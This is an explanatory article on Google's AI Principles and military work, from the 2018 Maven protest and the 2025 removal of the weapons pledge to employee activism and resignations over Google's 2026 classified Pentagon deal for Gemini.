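Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing" when they adopt ethical language and committees to look responsible, often in the hope of avoiding regulation, without changing their business. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) collects descriptions of corporate AI ethics as a fig leaf, a rubber stamp and an empty gesture. It adds that many researchers in the field depend on money from the companies they are supposed to hold to account.

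ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, published an analysis criticizing Google's Principles for vague language, too little transparency and an "ill-defined approach" to the excluded areas. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not specified how anyone would hold the company to them. Peter Eckersley, the chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Gizmodo that most of the Principles were well thought out, but he wanted independent and transparent review.

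Walker answered that the Principles were "intentionally high-level to allow flexibility as technology and circumstances evolve". His argument had merit, since a list of banned products written in 2018 would soon have been out of date, and the reviewers turned a vague aim about unfair bias into a definite policy on credit. Google, Microsoft and IBM also told Reuters that they would welcome clear but flexible regulation.

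The secrecy was a bigger problem than the vagueness. Courts apply vague words like "reasonable" all the time, but they publish their reasons and the losing side can usually appeal. Google published a few cases that it chose itself. "Ethics washing" is too harsh a description of the lending decision, because Google gave up a promising market. The term fits the weapons pledge better, because outsiders had no reliable way to tell whether Google was keeping the pledge.

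### Other principles and pledges of the time

Other companies had AI principles before Google, as the title of a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine indicates: *Google Is the Latest to Recognize Value of Adopting Ethical Standards* (2018). Microsoft had set up an ethics committee in 2017, and IBM did so in 2018. These companies were all responding to the same criticism of biased and intrusive software, which helps explain why fairness, safety and privacy recur in their principles. Google's list of things it would not do was more unusual, and Maven is the obvious reason it included weapons.

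In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, released a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. Thousands of AI researchers signed, as did DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. They promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using such weapons. The pledge came weeks after Google's Principles, probably mostly by coincidence, since the institute had already published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015. The pledge is narrower than Google's and would not have covered Maven, because people still reviewed what the software found.

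The Maven protest more likely influenced the Pentagon's own AI principles. In February 2020 the Defense Department declared that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had spent about 15 months drafting these principles, ending in October 2019. It therefore started soon after the protest, when the Pentagon had good reason to reassure engineers. But the Pentagon had had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and might well have written AI principles anyway. A lethal weapon can meet all five principles, so they would not satisfy an engineer who objects to working on any weapon.

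### The revision of February 2025

Google left the four exclusions in its *AI Principles* in place for more than six years, though by 2024 it had added a warning beneath them that "this list may evolve." The list was still online on 30 January 2025, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). On 4 February, Google replaced the whole document with a new version that had three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

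| Subject | Before 4 February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Excluded if mainly for causing or directly facilitating injury | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Excluded if "violating internationally accepted norms" | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Excluded if the purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight and due diligence to "align with" such principles |
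| Benefits and risks | A test for all projects, and part of the exclusion of "overall harm" | A test under "Bold innovation" |
| Human control | "appropriate human direction and control" | "appropriate human oversight" |

Google kept the weighing of benefits against risks but removed its outright refusals to build certain applications. It also weakened the reference to human rights. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to exercise "appropriate" oversight than a promise not to build something.

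Hassabis, by then the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that billions of people now used AI and it had become a general-purpose technology. Governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could share. Amid global competition for AI leadership, they believed that "democracies should lead" and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

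The first two reasons don't explain why Google had to drop the weapons pledge. AI's spread to billions of phones doesn't require Google to build a targeting system. The framework Google cited for its own reporting, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a method for managing risk and doesn't cover which weapons a company should refuse to build. The relevant argument is the one about democracies, which is close to Robert Work's reason for founding Maven in 2017. It is a reasonable case for some military work, but Google could have made it while keeping a narrower pledge, for example against weapons that attack people without a human decision. Commercial pressure probably contributed too, since OpenAI and Meta had loosened their own limits on military use in 2024.

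Hassabis had also changed his position. According to The Verge, he said in 2015 that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google prohibited using its technology for military or surveillance purposes.

Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) accused the company of backtracking on its own principles. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that Google had replaced specific commitments with vague ones just as militaries were using AI more in bombing, and that it should keep its original promises. EPIC also noted that the change came soon after President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Pichai had attended Trump's inauguration two weeks before the change. Nobody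 has shown that the new administration asked for the change, though the timing is suggestive.

A Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions from Tiku and De Vynck about the company's policies on weapons and surveillance. The company no longer had a published rule against weapons work when it negotiated the 2026 classified deal.

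## Tech worker activism at Google after Maven, 2018 to 2026

Employees who opposed military work could no longer appeal to the weapons pledge, so they had to rely on their leverage, which had been enough to get Google out of Maven in 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) is the most useful account of where that leverage came from.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, treated the protests as bargaining. Workers have bargaining power when they can hurt management for refusing their demands, and can avoid or withstand harm to themselves. AI specialists were in a strong position. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Employers struggled to replace specialists who left, and those specialists could soon find other well-paid jobs. Google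 was also more vulnerable than Palantir, because it needs the public to use its services, whereas Palantir relies on a few large clients. Belfield opens by quoting Demis Hassabis, who said that researchers who dislike what a company does should "vote with their feet".

Belfield's other explanation was that AI researchers shared a culture. They went to the same conferences, published openly and had strong norms of responsibility, which made it easier to agree on what to oppose. In a small British survey he cites, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

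Belfield also saw weaknesses. Few tech workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements could keep them quiet even after they left. The growing number of graduates entering the field might not share its culture, and supporters of military work might become more united than its opponents. Belfield's account fits Maven well, but he was explaining a handful of campaigns after the fact, and many who signed the 2018 letter were presumably not AI specialists.

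### Refusals, Dragonfly and the walkout

In early 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build the "air gap", or isolation from outside networks, that Google needed for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported in June that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had postponed the feature. The engineers were able to delay it because they would have had to do the work. Google eventually built an air-gapped version of its cloud.

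In August 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest. Two of them wrote that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", as Belfield records. Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project. Members of Congress and human rights groups had also criticized Dragonfly, so the employees deserve only part of the credit.

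The biggest protest was over sexual harassment. On 1 November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out after the New York Times reported that Google had given a large exit package to an executive accused of misconduct. The walkout helped end the rule that full-time staff had to settle disputes through private arbitration instead of in court, a change Google could make without giving up any customers.

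Employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce also wrote open letters in June 2018 opposing their companies' work with US immigration and border agencies. Belfield counts these among the less clearly successful efforts. In February 2019 Microsoft workers objected to a contract worth about $480 million for army headsets. Microsoft kept the contract, even though its engineers were also hard to replace.

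### How Google responded

In August 2019 Google issued guidelines that discouraged political arguments at work, and that autumn it made its weekly all-hands meetings monthly. Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, said the company also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She told Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan, "It is harder to organize internally now" (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

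Google dismissed four employees in November 2019, saying they had repeatedly broken its data-security rules by looking up and sharing documents unrelated to their jobs. The workers said Google was punishing them for organising, which for some included campaigning against its dealings with the US border agency. In December 2020, after an investigation, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally spying on workers and firing some of them. Such a complaint is not a ruling.

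In April 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon had signed with Israel in 2021. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. The company said they had disrupted work and kept colleagues out of the premises, and that everyone it dismissed had been directly involved. The organisers said some were only bystanders.

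The two sides also disagree about what the Nimbus contract covers. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes it as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers. Booth (2026) reported in the Guardian that the dispute continued in May 2026, when a British AI engineer filed a legal claim alleging that Google had dismissed him for protesting about Israel.

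Google's grounds for firing employees were easier to defend in 2024 than in 2019, because occupying an office breaks the rules more obviously than reading a colleague's documents does. But employees now knew they could lose their jobs if they protested.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes what followed in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had a Pentagon contract with limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February the Pentagon told the company to drop those limits within days or be labelled a "supply chain risk".

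Anthropic refused. The Pentagon applied the label and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first claimed that contractors had to give up Claude even in work unrelated to the military, but later backed down. Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

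OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for acting in an "opportunistic and sloppy" way, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). More than 500 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their chief executives to stand with Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*.

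Turner doubted that Google would respond to another mass petition, or even to 100 engineers quitting. He thought a few people Google could not replace would have more influence, above all Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to fight the deal, and persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits and a review body. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a decision.

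Google's 2018 decision to leave Maven slowed the negotiations. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because they feared it might pull out again, and that the court brief had added to their doubts.

### The letter and the deal of April 2026

On 27 April employees published a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. "We know that these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes," they wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that more than 580 people signed, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, and that a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. They also wanted Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and set up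 a standing ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026). One organiser told the Financial Times that the Maven protest had inspired them and that there was "almost total consensus" inside DeepMind against the work, though no published survey confirms this.

Google signed the deal hours after the letter came out, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. It did not tell its staff. Turner found out at 11:45 that night from a group on the messaging app Signal.

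Under the contract, the Pentagon may use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract adds that Gemini "should not be used for" autonomous weapons (including target selection) or mass surveillance inside the US without "appropriate" human oversight and control, but "should not" does not bind the Pentagon. Even if the Pentagon followed this wording, an officer could use Gemini to help choose targets as long as someone exercised oversight that the Pentagon considered appropriate.

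Google has no veto over lawful uses and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance and that Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

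Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was part of "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. She added that it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Managers also reassured employees that the Pentagon was getting only API access, which lets Pentagon software send requests to Gemini. That limit is less reassuring because Google can't see requests sent on an air-gapped classified network.

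Critics of the deal are partly concerned about future AI systems. A DeepMind researcher who opposed it told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, but was more worried that the contract would set a precedent for more capable systems.

Google had meanwhile advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software that would let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice, but told the government on 11 February that it was leaving. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Bloomberg, which saw the records, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's reviewers could therefore still stop a weapons project a year after the company had removed the weapons pledge. They knew what the drone software was for, but as Turner points out, nobody at Google can weigh the benefits and harms of classified uses that the company will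 never hear about. Google had much the same difficulty with JEDI in 2018.

### Resignations and the union at DeepMind

René Mayrhofer, who directed security for the Android platform, resigned in June. In a farewell note titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", he said the deal had made his departure "unavoidable" and complained that Google had given up its climate goals, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). Turner left on 9 June. He wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that society cannot rely on ethical people standing firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. Jeff Dean had left by early August, but no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon.

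Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and to know little about that use, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. Sofia Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids and began to doubt the company when she learned about Nimbus. She stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

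Liguori spoke out despite a clause in her contract that barred her for life from criticising DeepMind. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that other London staff have also complained about these restrictions. After the bad publicity, the company began looking at ways to amend the clause in existing contracts, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Employees have won little else since April.

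Some of Liguori's former colleagues are trying to form a union, an effort that began when Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. On 12 November 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny, summarising a WIRED report, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. The organisers want Google to leave its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries, and a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. Google says it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to decide.

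Google also argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays, not over which contracts the company signs. This argument is strong because compulsory recognition in Britain ordinarily covers pay, hours and holidays. A union could still give employees a safer way to organise, and a threat to strike would worry a company whose models need constant work. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a change in the law. At the start of December, the DeepMind organisers expected a ballot soon but had no date.

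### Why Google did not give way in 2026

The 2026 percentages below assume that Alphabet employed roughly 190,000 people.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 3,100 in early April, over 4,600 by 1 June | About 600 on 27 April, about 1,000 by 4 May |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | 3.6%, rising to 5.4% | 0.3%, rising to 0.5% |
| Timing of the letter | Seven months into the contract, before the decision on renewal | Hours before Google signed |
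| Other suppliers | Amazon and Microsoft were willing | Seven other companies had similar agreements by 1 May |
| Government pressure | No known threat of penalties | Penalties on Anthropic |
| Job market | Strong demand for engineers | Layoffs across the industry, but top AI researchers still scarce |

The share of staff who signed was about a tenth of what it had been. One reason is that many people had not heard of the deal, or even of the letter, according to the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan. Google's limits on internal discussion probably contributed, but they did not make a large petition impossible. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports that union leaders gave Pichai a petition with 4,500 signatures in July, asking for protection from layoffs. That campaign had union backing and concerned employees'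 own jobs. It suggests that employees could still organise on a large scale, and that fewer were willing to do so over military work.

Timing also hurt the 2026 protesters. In 2018 Google could satisfy employees by letting a contract expire. Most employees heard about the 2026 deal only after Google had signed it, when meeting their demands would have meant breaking a new agreement. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Turner and others had been warning executives since February, when refusing the deal would have been easier.

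Laura Nolan and the DeepMind researcher both blame the job market, where layoffs and automation have made workers easier to replace. This explanation is convincing for ordinary software engineers but less so for DeepMind, which, according to Steinhorn, has not had layoffs in years and worries about losing people. The scarcity that Belfield described still protected the top researchers, but they did not use that leverage together before the deal. Turner's plan came to depend on Dean, who as far as Turner could tell never threatened to leave. Most of the known resignations came months later and one at a time. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal, but this was never tested.

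The availability of rival suppliers is a weak explanation by itself, since the Pentagon could also turn to other companies in 2018. But the presence of rivals made the deal less embarrassing for Google. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon named Google on 1 May as one of eight companies with classified-network agreements. OpenAI had already drawn much of the public anger, whereas the bad press in 2018 had been about Google.

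Government pressure was new, and the treatment of Anthropic showed Google what might happen if it refused. This pressure may well explain why Google accepted such weak terms, but not why it wanted the work. Google had removed its weapons pledge almost a year before the Pentagon's January memo, and its Gemini chatbot was already powering the Pentagon's new AI platform in December 2025. Google also left the drone contest without any known penalty.

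The change in Google's business probably mattered most. Maven was a small contract for a company that was still trying to become a military supplier. By April 2026, Google had a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and was supplying AI agents for the department's three million personnel, according to The Next Web. Refusing classified work would have risked losing an existing customer, which Google's leaders had already decided they wanted to keep.
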